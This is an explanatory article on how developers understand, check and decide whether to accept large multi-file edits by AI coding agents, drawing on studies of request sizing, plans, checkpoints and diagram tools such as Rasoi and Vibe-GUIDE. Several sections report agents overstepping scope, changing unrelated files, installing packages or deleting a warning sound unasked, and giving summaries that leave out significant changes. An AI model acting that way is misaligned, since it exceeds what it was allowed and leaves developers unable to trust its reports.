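# How developers understand, check and decide whether to accept large multi-file code changes made by AI tools

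## What a large multi-file edit is, and what it means to understand and trust one

Software developers now leave much of their coding to AI tools. Early tools completed a line or block that a person had begun, while newer ones can change a dozen files in response to one sentence. A coding agent is an AI tool that reads a project, edits its files and runs commands by itself to carry out a request. A multi-file edit is a change it makes to several files for a single request. There is no agreed minimum size. For *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with professional developers on ways to review such edits, and sought participants with experience of AI-generated changes to three or more files. Someone then has to decide whether to keep code that no human wrote.

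### From one request to edits in many files

Most programs spread the code for a single feature over many files. In a web shop, one file might contain the checkout page, another the code that calculates the amount due, and a third the code that saves the order to the database. A change to how customers pay requires edits to all three, and the files still have to work together afterwards.

An agent turns a request into an edit by running a loop. A large language model, which can only produce text, is connected to ordinary software called the harness, which can open files and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists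 a folder's contents. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back. This can happen hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool.

Anthropic's guide to its own agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When asked to fix a bug in a login system, the agent can search for the relevant files, read several of them, make coordinated edits across them and run the tests, unlike an assistant that can read only the open file.

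Bolin points out that the main output is often the changed code, but every turn also ends with a short message to the user, and no step in the loop Bolin describes checks that message against the files. The model also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude, the company's model, stops work on an ordinary request when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. A "finished" edit is therefore one that the model has judged to be finished, which is weaker evidence that the work is complete than it may seem.

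A setting determines how much of the work the developer watches. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and command. In its automatic mode, a second program screens most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start in automatic mode, and a developer using it may not look at the change until the agent has edited all the files.

### An invented example: paying with store credit

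In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to add store credit as a payment option in a web shop. The agent changes 620 lines across 12 files.

| Part of the invented change | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| The store-credit feature | 5 | 310 |
| Tests | 3 | 180 |
| Clean-up of date formatting | 2 | 90 |
| Library upgrade and its settings | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 620 |

The agent's summary reads "adds store credit; all tests pass". Half of the changed lines implement the feature. The developer did not ask for the date clean-up. The request also did not mention the library upgrade, which installs a newer version of a package of ready-made code that the shop depends on. The feature may or may not need the newer version, and the developer can't tell from the summary because it leaves out the upgrade.

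To see what happened, the developer opens a diff, a display of the lines a change adds and removes, file by file. Most tools show removed lines in red with a minus sign and added lines in green with a plus sign. A line that the agent altered appears twice, in its old form and its new one:

```
- amount_due = order.total
+ amount_due = order.total - credit_used
```

The diff shows every changed line but omits the unchanged ones, including lines elsewhere in the program that use `amount_due` and may now receive a number they were not written to handle.

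If the shop has a team, the developer will probably open a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the shared code. Teammates can read the diff, comment on it, and approve it or send it back. A pull request usually sets off continuous integration (CI), a service that builds the project and runs its automated tests. These are small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what the developers expect. One test might create an order for 30 euros, apply 10 euros of credit and report a failure unless the card payment comes to 20 euros.

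"All tests pass" therefore means that the software behaved as expected in the cases that a person or an AI tool wrote tests for. In this example, the agent wrote 180 lines of those tests itself.

### Running the code and reasoning through it

A person can check code by running it or by reasoning through it. Running it includes automated tests and trying the program by hand. In an online shop, for example, the developer might put a jacket in the basket, apply some credit and check the bill. The result is strong evidence, but only for that jacket and that amount of credit.

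Reasoning means reading the code and working out what it would do. It can cover cases that nobody has run. A developer who reads the calculation above can ask what happens when the credit exceeds the price, and can notice a changed setting that doesn't appear on any screen. Reasoning takes time, and its accuracy depends on how well the developer understands how the 12 files fit together. Each method tends to catch things that the other misses, so a developer needs a reason to skip either one.

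### Vibe coding

Some people build software by telling an AI what to make and judging mostly by results, with little or no reading of the code. This is called vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in a February 2025 post on X, which Fowler (2026) reprints in full in *Vibe Coding*. Karpathy described a way of working in which one can "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change, no longer read the diffs, and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, Karpathy worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. Karpathy did set a modest limit, calling the approach "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

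Almost from the start, programmers followed the post only loosely. For *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) searched YouTube and Twitch in March and early April 2025 for recorded sessions under that name, then analysed five videos totalling about eight and a half hours. The programmers scanned new code quickly, tried the application, and sometimes edited by hand. They came to trust the tool through repeated checks, and they did not accept everything it produced. The sample is small, and it favoured programmers who thought aloud at length, who may be more deliberate than most.

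*Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by researchers at Microsoft and three universities, analysed 134 Reddit threads and LinkedIn posts with more than 5,000 comments. The researchers also interviewed 11 people who had tried vibe coding, including one who had never programmed before and one with 46 years of experience. They found no single definition of the term. Some people applied it to any use of a language model to produce code from plain language. A few applied it only when a developer uses AI-generated code without understanding it, which one Reddit commenter described as "approving pull requests you don't understand".

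Pimenova and colleagues arrange these views along a range from delegation to co-creation. In delegation, the person keeps the design and hands over defined pieces of implementation. In co-creation, the AI also takes part in decisions about features and architecture, to the point where one interviewee described the model as leading the process. Delegation therefore hands over less than co-creation, though the word may suggest otherwise. More trust moves people towards co-creation.

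Their material also shows that people adjust their caution to the stakes. Commenters were happy to vibe code small tools for themselves but grew wary when passwords or other people's data were involved. One developer advised users to "read the code line by line, and test what the code does", which Karpathy's description of vibe coding rules out. Another commenter lost track of a session and ended up with 30 changed files and hours of work not yet saved to the project's history. The researchers deliberately did not count how often each theme came up, so the study shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

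In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 publications, of which 76 were peer-reviewed and the rest were preprints, blogs, guides and similar sources. They define vibe coding, at minimum, as a developer expressing intent mainly in natural language and one or more language models generating and revising the code in response. This definition doesn't depend on how closely anyone reads the code. Karpathy's version adds that line-by-line review shrinks or disappears and that the developer accepts or rejects the code mainly on its behaviour. The reviewers place that version at one end of a range of oversight, with structured testing and human review at the other. Of 157 publications relevant to working methods, 69 describe automated tests, CI checks or similar validation as part of the practice. This count reflects what authors wrote about and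 is little evidence of what most users do.

Pimenova and colleagues' range describes who makes the decisions, while Siddeeq and colleagues' describes how much checking follows. These can vary separately, since a developer can make every design decision and still never open the diff. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses "vibe coding" even more broadly, for any session in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved, whether or not anyone read it. Such sessions made up 41.1% of those recorded. Fowler, a long-standing writer on software design, objects to this broader use. Many programmers now let a model write all their code but still review it carefully, and Fowler would call that agentic programming, because it differs from vibe coding in both use and consequences. Fowler seems right for any question about checking, because readers can no longer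 tell from the label alone whether a person looked at the code.

### Comprehension, trust and calibration

Comprehension is how well a person can say what code does and why, measured against the task they need it for. A developer who must approve the store-credit change needs to know how it alters the amount a customer pays, but one who must later repair the calculation needs to know much more. Trust is willingness to rely on a change without checking it further, and vibe coding in Karpathy's sense combines trust with very little comprehension.

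People often trust code they do not understand, and they often have good reason to. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Ken Thompson's argument that anyone who runs a program also relies on the compiler that translated it into machine instructions, and on the tools behind that compiler, none of which the user can directly inspect. It is just as common to understand code and not trust it. In the invented example, the developer might follow all 90 lines that tidy up the dates and still reject them because another part of the shop may expect dates in the old form. Understanding a change better can lower a developer's trust in it, and should do so when the change is faulty.

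Research on automation distinguishes two mistakes people make in trusting a system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) defines over-trust as confidence in a system that does not warrant it, and under-trust as the rejection of a system that is safe and reliable. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) connects over-trust with misuse and insufficient trust with disuse, and describes calibration as matching a user's trust to what the system can do.

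That description applies to a system as a whole, but a reviewer has to judge the individual parts of a change. An agent can write 300 sound lines and 10 bad ones in the same session, so even an accurate opinion of the agent is little help in judging a given line. For a code change, trust calibration means matching the amount of checking to the actual risk of each part. A developer who accepts the library upgrade without review because the tests passed may be over-trusting it, while one who rewrites correct checkout code by hand only because an AI produced it is under-trusting it and redoing finished work.

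The risk of a change also depends on whether a developer reviews it before it is committed. Pranav V and colleagues consider the same patch, which fixes a failing test, in two settings. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits it without review, the severity of a possible failure matters most, since nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software is in use. Their framework is conceptual and they ran no experiment to test it, but it takes little proof to show that identical code can call for different evidence in different settings.

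### How the job differs from reviewing a colleague's work

Developers have long reviewed one another's changes before merging them into the shared code. Heander and colleagues describe review as a largely human exercise, in which the reviewer works out what a colleague meant to do and weighs it against the project's needs. Review also spreads knowledge through a team and lets senior developers teach junior ones.

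With an agent's change, the reviewer is often the person who made the request. Heander and colleagues therefore treat that person as a co-author who already knows the project and the reasons for the change, and who can skip most of the orientation that a review normally starts with. This is only partly true, since the developer in the store-credit example knows why the shop wants store credit but not why the agent upgraded a library. Knowing the request can also mislead the developer into reading the intended behaviour into code that does something else. And when the change goes on to a pull request, a teammate who wrote neither the request nor the code may have to review it.

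Acceptance also becomes more provisional, because a reviewer can accept part of the agent's work, ask it to redo the rest, and have a new diff to review minutes later.

After a few months, a reviewer also learns a colleague's habits, such as taking care with code that handles money but neglecting error messages, and can adjust the review to match. Heander and colleagues argue that nobody can learn an AI model's strengths and weaknesses this way, because they are uneven and partly random. The reviewer also can't count on the model's answer when asking about intent, since its account of its own reasoning may be made up after the fact. An agent can also do things besides writing code, such as installing a package, which a reviewer of a colleague's work seldom has to think about.

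When people are unsure of their code, they may leave a comment such as "not sure about this bit". According to Heander and colleagues, AI-generated changes have the same apparent confidence throughout, which makes it hard for reviewers to match their effort to the risk. In the store-credit diff, the 40 lines of the library upgrade appear in the same red and green as the 310 lines of the feature, and nothing on the screen shows which lines are more likely to be right.

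## Deciding how much to ask for at once

A developer can ask an agent for a whole feature in one message, as in the store-credit example, or ask for it in parts and check the code after each part. The developer makes this choice before any code exists, and it largely determines how big a diff someone will have to read.

### One request or three

In the invented example, the five files that implement the feature fall into three parts. The developer could first ask for a balance that records each customer's credit, then for a checkout that accepts credit, and finally for refunds that take credit into account. Each request would also produce a test file of 60 lines.

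| Request (invented example) | Feature code | Tests | Whole diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 2 files, 90 lines | 1 file, 60 lines | 3 files, 150 lines |
| Checkout | 2 files, 140 lines | 1 file, 60 lines | 3 files, 200 lines |
| Refunds | 1 file, 80 lines | 1 file, 60 lines | 2 files, 140 lines |
| Total | 5 files, 310 lines | 3 files, 180 lines | 8 files, 490 lines |

The total is 490 lines instead of 620 because none of the requests includes the date clean-up or the library upgrade. An agent may still make changes nobody asked for, but an unexpected settings file is easier to spot among three files than among twelve.

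Small steps also make faults easier to locate. Suppose a customer pays for a 30-euro order with 10 euros of credit and 20 euros by card, then returns it. The agent's refund code in the example mistakenly sends the full 30 euros to the card and also restores the 10 euros of credit, so the customer gains 10 euros. A developer who had already checked the balance and the checkout would look first at the 80 lines of refund code. After a single broad request, the cause could be anywhere in 310 lines, or in the library upgrade. Small steps also let the developer correct a mistake, such as storing balances in whole euros, before the checkout and the refunds depend on it.

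One reason to make a broad request is convenience, since the developer has to write a message, wait and review the result for each extra request. Some edits also only work together. If the agent renames `amount_due` in one file but not in the others that use it, the program breaks, so a single request should cover the full renaming. Other edits work separately but may be unsafe to release separately. If the shop released the checkout change before the refund change, its old refund code would send 30 euros to the card of a customer who had paid only 20 with it. The developer can review those two changes on different days but should release them together.

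Splitting the work can also hide a fault in how two parts work together. For example, the refund code may look right to someone who no longer remembers what the checkout code records about each payment.

### Writing an instruction or editing a summary

Developers also choose how to word a request, and the size of the edit affects that choice. Tang, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification*, studied 15 developers who changed existing code with PASTA, a plug-in the researchers built for JetBrains code editors. After selecting some code, the developer can either type an instruction or use what the researchers call summary-mediated prompting, in which the model describes the code in one to three sentences, the developer edits that description until it fits the code they want, and the model rewrites the code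 to match. In the invented shop, a developer might edit the description from "charges the card for the order total" to "charges the card for the order total minus store credit".

Ten of the participants were graduate students and five were professional developers. They averaged nearly seven years of programming experience. Each had three 20-minute tasks: changing a small neural network, improving a line graph and improving a browser extension that translates text. Most knew the general area but not the particular programming library. PASTA used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and showed each result as a diff. Participants could switch freely between the two methods, and the researchers asked them to avoid editing code by hand.

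Participants typed instructions for 63.2% of their prompts and edited summaries for the other 36.8%. The tasks consisted of smaller requirements, and success varied with the method participants used on each.

| Method used on a requirement | Share of requirements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 42.2% | 84.2% |
| Summaries only | 31.9% | 93.0% |
| Both | 25.9% | 80.0% |

These figures can't show that summaries caused the better results, because participants chose the method themselves. They may have picked summaries for edits that were easier to get right, and some of those who used both methods may have switched because the first one had failed. The samples are also small. The percentages are consistent with 40 successes in 43 attempts with summaries and 48 in 57 with instructions. If those are the counts, four more failures with summaries would have erased the gap.

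Participants' median ratings favoured summaries for help in understanding the code (6 against 4) and instructions for ease of specifying a change (6 against 5). Both differences were statistically significant, but ratings for control did not differ significantly. In interviews, participants meant different things by control. Some wanted speed and freedom of wording, while others wanted to keep the model from changing code that already worked. The second group liked summaries because leaving a sentence unchanged marked behaviour that the model should preserve.

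Participants used summaries to navigate the code as well as to make requests. One began with a summary of a whole file, then narrowed the selection to a function of about 50 lines. Another complained that the model summarized the code differently each time, which makes it awkward to refine a change over several rounds.

Developers seemed to drop summaries and type an instruction when the edit was broad, but the evidence is thin. Two participants said they did this because there was too much to read and edit. Logged code selections were slightly longer for typed instructions, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, developers making large changes would lose help with understanding code when they have the most of it to understand.

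In interviews for Tang and colleagues' study of PASTA, five of the 15 participants expressed low trust in large changes or changes across files, and one preferred incremental updates because they gave more control. The study did not test large multi-file edits, because PASTA changed only the code that a participant had selected and the tasks were kept light enough for a short session. It shows that some developers are wary of such edits, but it does not show whether working in smaller steps gives better code.

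### Whether smaller steps give better code

The most direct evidence from people at work comes from *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 Microsoft developers using the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor. They worked on 33 open issues (reported bugs or requested features) in projects they had contributed to before. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once. Others gave it one part at a time and moved on only when they were satisfied with the result. Developers succeeded on 83% of the issues they tackled in parts and 38% of those they handed over whole. Working in parts took an average of 11.0 prompts per issue, compared with 7.0 when they handed over the whole issue.

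The gap is large, but these developers also chose their own strategy. Those who worked in parts read the existing code on more issues (83% against 60%) and more often told the agent what they knew about the project. Either habit could explain some of their success. One participant handed over self-contained issues whole and guided the agent step by step through those that touched several parts of the program. If others did the same, the developers working in parts had harder issues, and their success would be more impressive. Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from so few issues. Most of the participants were also new to Cursor, and the model behind it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is several generations old.

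A small request did not always produce a small change. The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that asked for no code changes. Developers grew uneasy as the agent took more actions, and they stopped it early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of those with three or fewer.

An experiment can avoid the problem of self-chosen strategies by giving the same models the same work in different ways. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 61 tasks, each divided into two to eight stages. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received every requirement at the start, 51.6% when they received the requirements stage by stage, and 64.1% when they also received reports of failed requirements along the way. The final requirements and tests were identical in all three conditions.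 The 11-point gain from staging alone has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 19 points, so it is unlikely to be due to the particular projects chosen.

Some of that gain may come from the model doing more work rather than from smaller requests. The average run used 6.9 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) when the model was given everything upfront, and 12.1 million when it was given the work in stages. For GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model in the experiment, staging raised completion from 59.0% to 68.9% but used more than five times as many tokens. A developer who sent one broad request and then told the agent to go over the whole job again might get part of the same benefit, but the experiment did not test this.

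Feng and colleagues also found problems with working in small steps. In the runs with failure reports, 11.4% of the requirements that had worked at one stage failed at a later one. A developer who approved the balance code before the agent wrote the checkout would therefore need to retest the balance afterwards. The models also had trouble with edits that work only when made together. On the nine tasks that no model completed, inconsistent handling of shared data between components was the main cause of 32.4% of the failures, compared with 2.6% on tasks that at least one model completed. The agent could repair one component and leave the others inconsistent with it.

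Two other experiments from 2026 suggest the opposite. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a developer who began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and revealed the requirements gradually. The best agents solved about 50% of the 75 tasks when they had the full description at the start, but only about 25% with the simulated developer, at 2.3 to 3.5 times the cost. A forgotten requirement was one of the two most common reasons for failure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to gradual work, because in some failed runs the simulated developer never mentioned a requirement that the agent needed.

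In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) had coding agents build machine-learning systems from 20 published research papers. Some agents received the complete paper at the start, while others received the design gradually over about 60 requests. Having the complete paper led to more faithful and better-connected code on 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and 14 of 20 with Codex. The difference was clearest in how well the pieces fitted together. When agents had the full design at the start, later code used about 30% of the functions and other building blocks that earlier parts of the program offered. When they received the design gradually, it used about 15%, which suggests that they often wrote a new piece where a suitable one already existed.

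Besides changing the size of each request, these two experiments hid later requirements from the agent, so it had to make early decisions that those requirements could overturn. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) supports this reading. It reports that models do much worse when the instructions for a task arrive gradually over a conversation, but can avoid the problem when the task divides into subtasks that each make sense alone.

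The results of Feng and colleagues don't fully fit this explanation. More than half of the later requirements in their tasks depended on information that the agent could not have had earlier, yet the staged runs still did better. This may be because their tasks had at most eight stages, and the researchers had checked that each stage could be completed and tested before the next began. Sixty requests that start from a deliberately loose idea are much harder to keep track of.

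It also matters who makes the requests. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model play four kinds of user, based on recorded coding sessions: a software architect, a product manager, a new developer and someone who could not code. The reference solutions averaged 10.2 files and 768 changed lines, close to the size of the store-credit change. Averaged over 13 models, the agents' code passed 78.5% of the tests for new functions with the architect and 35.6% with the new developer, although both users exchanged about 26 messages with the agent. When 11 of the models were given all the requirements at once, each did worse than with the architect but better than with any of the other three users. Splitting the work therefore seems to help people who can divide it sensibly and notice what is wrong with each part, and may hurt those who can't. However, a simulated architect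 is only a rough stand-in for a real one.

Together, the experiments favour describing the whole job first and then asking for one part at a time, although none of them tested exactly that. In the closest test, Yan and colleagues extended Claude Code to keep a running record of design decisions and give it to the agent before each request. This recovered 90% of what the agent had lost through gradual disclosure.

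In the invented example, the developer's first message could describe the balance, the checkout and the refunds, including the rule that a refund returns to the card only what the customer paid by card. In the same message, the developer would ask the agent to build only the balance. The agent could design the balance with refunds in mind, and the developer would have 150 lines to check. Later, the developer could review the refund code against the written rule.

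Some professionals already work this way. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports a survey of professional developers with 99 responses. One respondent supplied a coding plan and an architecture plan, then had a person check the work after each task "to avoid drift". Another divided big projects into small tasks and kept to-do lists. Both thought agents were good at following well-defined plans, so their accounts illustrate the practice but don't show how common or successful it is. Other developers ask for smaller pieces just so they can keep up with the code.

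### Plans and confirmations

Several tools now write a plan before they write code. In Cursor's *Plan mode*, the agent explores the project, may ask questions, and writes a plan that the developer can edit before clicking "Build". A one-page plan is much quicker to correct than a dozen changed files. In the example, if the plan listed the library upgrade, the developer could question the upgrade before it happened.

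Planning takes time, and not every change needs it. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends a plan for unclear requirements, uncertain architecture and restructuring that affects much of the code, and advises developers to skip it for renames, formatting and obvious bug fixes. Adding store credit affects payments and several parts of the shop, so it is probably worth planning.

Plans in Salesforce's coding tool have a section for goals and another for "non-goals", which are things the agent should leave out. The developer in the example could list date formatting and library versions as non-goals. This addresses the 130 unrequested lines more directly than splitting the request does, but the agent may not follow the instruction, so the developer still has to check the diff.

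Approving a plan doesn't by itself limit how much code the agent changes at once. Once the developer clicks "Build" in Cursor or "Approve Plan" in the Salesforce tool, the agent starts carrying out the plan, and a three-task plan can still produce a single 620-line diff. A developer who wants three separate diffs has to ask for the tasks one at a time.

A good plan is also weak evidence of good code. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model score agents' plans, and then the first version of their code, against the same list of the task's goals. The strongest agents covered more than 80% of the goals in their plans, but almost all agents scored lower on the code. Part of the drop occurred because the model graded plans more leniently, but the agents also left out details when they wrote the code.

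Confirmation settings, such as Claude Code's manual mode, work on a smaller scale. *Plan Mode and Auto-Accept Mode* describes a similar setting in Command Code, another vendor's agent. It sits between a plan mode, in which the agent cannot change files or run commands, and an auto-accept mode. When developers approve each edit separately, the edits may be too small to judge. A change to the amount due can look fine in one file and still be wrong because of an edit that the agent has not made yet. A complete part, such as the balance with its tests, is usually a better unit to check.

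### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint is a saved state of the files that the developer can return to. If a step fails, the developer can discard the agent's edits and ask again in different words. A checkpoint after the balance request, for example, would let the developer throw away a bad attempt at the checkout and keep the balance changes. Without one, a developer can end a long session like a commenter in Pimenova and colleagues' study, who had 30 changed files and hours of unsaved work.

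However, undo may not cover every change an agent makes. The feature in Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* tracks changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes it makes by running commands, which is the usual way to upgrade a library. In the store-credit example, rewinding could restore the checkout code but leave the new library version in place. Such leftover changes can be serious. In Kumar and colleagues' study, one participant had to abandon an issue because a long series of commands had corrupted the working environment.

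Developers in that study returned to a checkpoint on only 15% of issues and generally preferred to ask the agent to correct its work. One of them thought it would often be better to revert or explain the task in more detail. The results of Feng and colleagues lend some support to that view. When a stage failed and the agent received a report of the failure, it got everything right within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. Nearly half of those failures came from nine very hard tasks in one programming language, so corrections probably succeed more often on ordinary changes. Feng and colleagues did not test whether starting again would have worked more often than correcting.

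Checkpoints can also encourage larger steps. Salesforce suggests that developers use them to "leverage auto-approve mode more confidently", since they can always roll back. Developers have to notice a fault before they can undo it, so this is reasonable for an experiment whose failure will be obvious, such as a new page layout. The refund fault would not be obvious, because the shop would keep running and customers who received too much money might not complain.

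## Checking which parts of the program changed

When the agent stops, the developer can check whether it changed every part they named and left the rest alone before reading any of the edit closely. This check is quick and shows the developer where to look, but it doesn't show whether the code is right.

It helps developers to list the parts they expect to change before they check the edit. For a store credit feature, these would be the balance, the checkout, the refunds and some tests for each. Any other change needs an explanation.

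### What agents add

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways an agent can exceed its task, including creating files nobody requested, changing or deleting unrelated files, and altering the environment in which the program runs, for instance by installing a package. In the paper's tests, Claude Code, running a 2025 model, only had to fill in a missing function. It made unnecessary changes to the environment in 9.8% of runs and changed unrelated files in 1.0%. Those rates are probably out of date, but the distinction between environment changes and file changes still matters, because a package installed on the developer's machine may not appear in the diff.

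Developers complain about agents overreaching in real use. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes of developers pushing back against an agent in 20,574 recorded sessions. In 10.2% of these episodes, the agent had gone beyond the stated scope, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question about it, or by adding infrastructure to a narrow task. This share fell between early 2025 and April 2026, but the count excludes any overreach that the developer didn't notice or mention.

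Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, directly measured how much of an agent's change is unneeded. They took 7,660 successful changes by 18 models, removed one block of changed lines at a time, and reran the tests that define the task. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On a set of 500 Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11% of the models' code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the human developers', though the models' share was higher under a stricter standard. On a second set of tasks, which involved building features and so were more like the store-credit job, about a fifth of the code blocks were unneeded for both agents and humans.

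A large diff is therefore poor evidence that an agent did more than the task required. But when an agent does add unneeded code, that code usually changes how the program behaves. On the Python tasks, 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed did so.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case where such an addition did damage. The task was to add one option to the code that writes tables in Astropy, an astronomy library. A single agent completed this in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In a second set-up, one AI model reviewed the agent's plan and another criticised the review. The review included a question about what would happen if a user read a table separately. In response, the agent added a new reading function and removed an existing variable. The change grew to 32 lines and failed the tests.

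AI agents do not reliably identify unneeded changes in their own code or describe everything they changed. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every block of their diffs and drop what they couldn't justify, the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 432 agent pull requests whose descriptions did not fully match the code and found that 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes.

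### What a list of files hides

Every diff comes with a list of the changed files, which takes seconds to read. From the list, a developer can easily spot a file that has no obvious place in the change, but not an unrequested edit inside a file they expected to change. The list also doesn't show how the files depend on one another.

Code often depends on code in other files. A function is a named piece of code that other code can call, and a reader often has to understand the called function to understand its caller. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) examined 15 pull requests in which many of the changed functions called one another. One of the researchers judged 110 called functions necessary for understanding their callers, and 58 of those were in a different file from the caller. In a larger sample of 7,490 pull requests, calls linked at least half of the changed functions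 in 39.6% of the pull requests. The median share of changed functions linked by calls was 30%, so a list of changed files omits many more of these links in some pull requests than in others.

The researchers also watched seven developers review unfamiliar code. On GitHub's file-by-file page, one spent a long time looking for a function's definition and gave up. Another relied on the browser's search box.

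In the invented shop, the file list would show that the agent changed the date-formatting code, but not that the invoices and order history use it, so the developer might not think to check them.

### Rasoi: comparing two maps of the program

One alternative is to draw the program as a diagram before and after the edit and mark the differences. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool of the same name that does this. The diagram shows parts of the program as nodes, and relations between them, such as one part sending data to another, as links.

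Rasoi follows C4, an established way of drawing software at four levels of detail. For a web shop, the top level shows the shop and the outside services it uses, such as a card-payment company. The second level shows large pieces such as the website and the database, the third shows components such as the checkout, and the fourth shows the code itself. A developer can start at the top and open only the parts that look surprising.

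Rasoi maps a program from a structured description that the coding agent writes after an edit, following rules the developer gives the agent. The description lists the program's parts and the links between them, with a fixed identifier for each. Rasoi compares it with the previous description, colours whatever the agent added, modified or removed, and displays a count of each.

Twelve developers, nine of them graduate students, used Rasoi on their own projects for seven days. All regularly worked with coding agents. The researchers set no tasks, and the participants' work included moving a system from one database service to another, reorganising code, fixing bugs and adding features. The researchers asked participants about their experience each day and interviewed them at the end.

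One participant had asked an agent to divide a portfolio website's code into modules, or separate parts with distinct jobs. Before running the result, they opened Rasoi and saw no new nodes on the map, even at the most detailed level. That made them suspicious, and when they ran the site, they found it broken. They couldn't have learned the cause from the map alone, because the agent draws it and may have failed either to create the modules or to draw them. A file list showing no new files might have prompted the same suspicion.

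A file list would have been less help in the other case. A participant working on an Android accessibility service asked the agent to make the system more robust. The participant had not asked for any removals, but Rasoi's summary of the changes included a "-1" because the agent had deleted a short sound that warned users. An ordinary diff would have shown the deletion as some red lines among many others, whereas Rasoi showed it as a missing part.

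A third participant used the map to check whether an agent had made all the necessary changes when it extended a machine-learning project. The agent had not updated the scripts that load and evaluate the model, which explained why training seemed to run but the results barely improved.

At the end of the week, 11 of the 12 participants agreed that Rasoi helped them understand how a change fitted into the larger system, and 10 felt more confident in their own understanding. Only two said it increased their trust in the agent. This makes sense for a checking tool, since seeing the agent's work more clearly is as likely to reveal faults as to reassure the developer. Eight found Rasoi most useful at particular moments, typically after a large change, rather than throughout their work.

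These opinions come from people who had no other tool to compare it with. Nobody knows how many unwanted changes the participants missed, or whether they would have caught the same ones by spending as much time reading file diffs.

### Vibe-GUIDE: a graph that stays on screen

Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) did run a comparison in *Vibe-GUIDE*, though of a somewhat different tool. Vibe-GUIDE shows a graph of the project next to the chat with the agent. A module's card blinks while the agent works on that module's files, and a changed module stays highlighted until the developer's next action.

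To build the graph, a separate language model reads the whole project and describes it as modules, the features inside them, and links labelled with phrases such as "feeds into". It records which files and functions belong to each module, so the tool can highlight the right card when a file changes. The model names modules after what they do rather than their files, and aims for no more than eight to keep the overview readable. Clicking a module reveals its features.

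The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use either the full tool or the same tool without the graph. The developers had 15 minutes for each of three tasks on a text-formatting program, and each task built on the one before. They then answered questions about the program, which they could still look at in their assigned version of the tool.

| Measure | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
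| Understanding of the features they built (median, out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Points for relations between components (group total) | 37 | 27 |
| Points for exact code locations (group total) | 7 | 17 |
| Time on task 1 (median minutes) | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Time on task 2 (median minutes) | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Time on task 3 (median minutes) | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Trust in the agent (median, from 4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

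Both groups had a low overall understanding, each earning 44 of a possible 128 points. Graph users knew more about how components worked together, while chat users knew more about where particular code was. Knowing how components work together is probably more useful for judging what a change might affect, because developers can usually search for a location they have forgotten.

These results are tentative because each group had only eight people. The 95% confidence intervals for overall understanding, relations and locations all include no difference, and the interval for overall understanding is wide enough to allow a substantial advantage for either group. An AI model scored the answers, and no person scored them independently. The clearest difference was in pace. After the first task, chat users slowed by a median of 4.5 minutes and graph users by 0.4 minutes. The researchers had not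 planned this comparison and treat it as something to test again.

All 48 attempts passed the tests supplied with the tasks, so the study can't show whether the graph leads to better code. It also didn't measure whether people noticed unrequested changes. Participants' behaviour suggests that a graph alone won't make people inspect what changed. The graph named the affected modules after 19 updates, but in only nine of those cases did participants inspect one of the modules or its links before their next request. All eight graph users said they had accepted some changes without really checking them. Several still wanted diffs or independent tests, which the graph did not provide.

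### Errors and gaps in the diagrams

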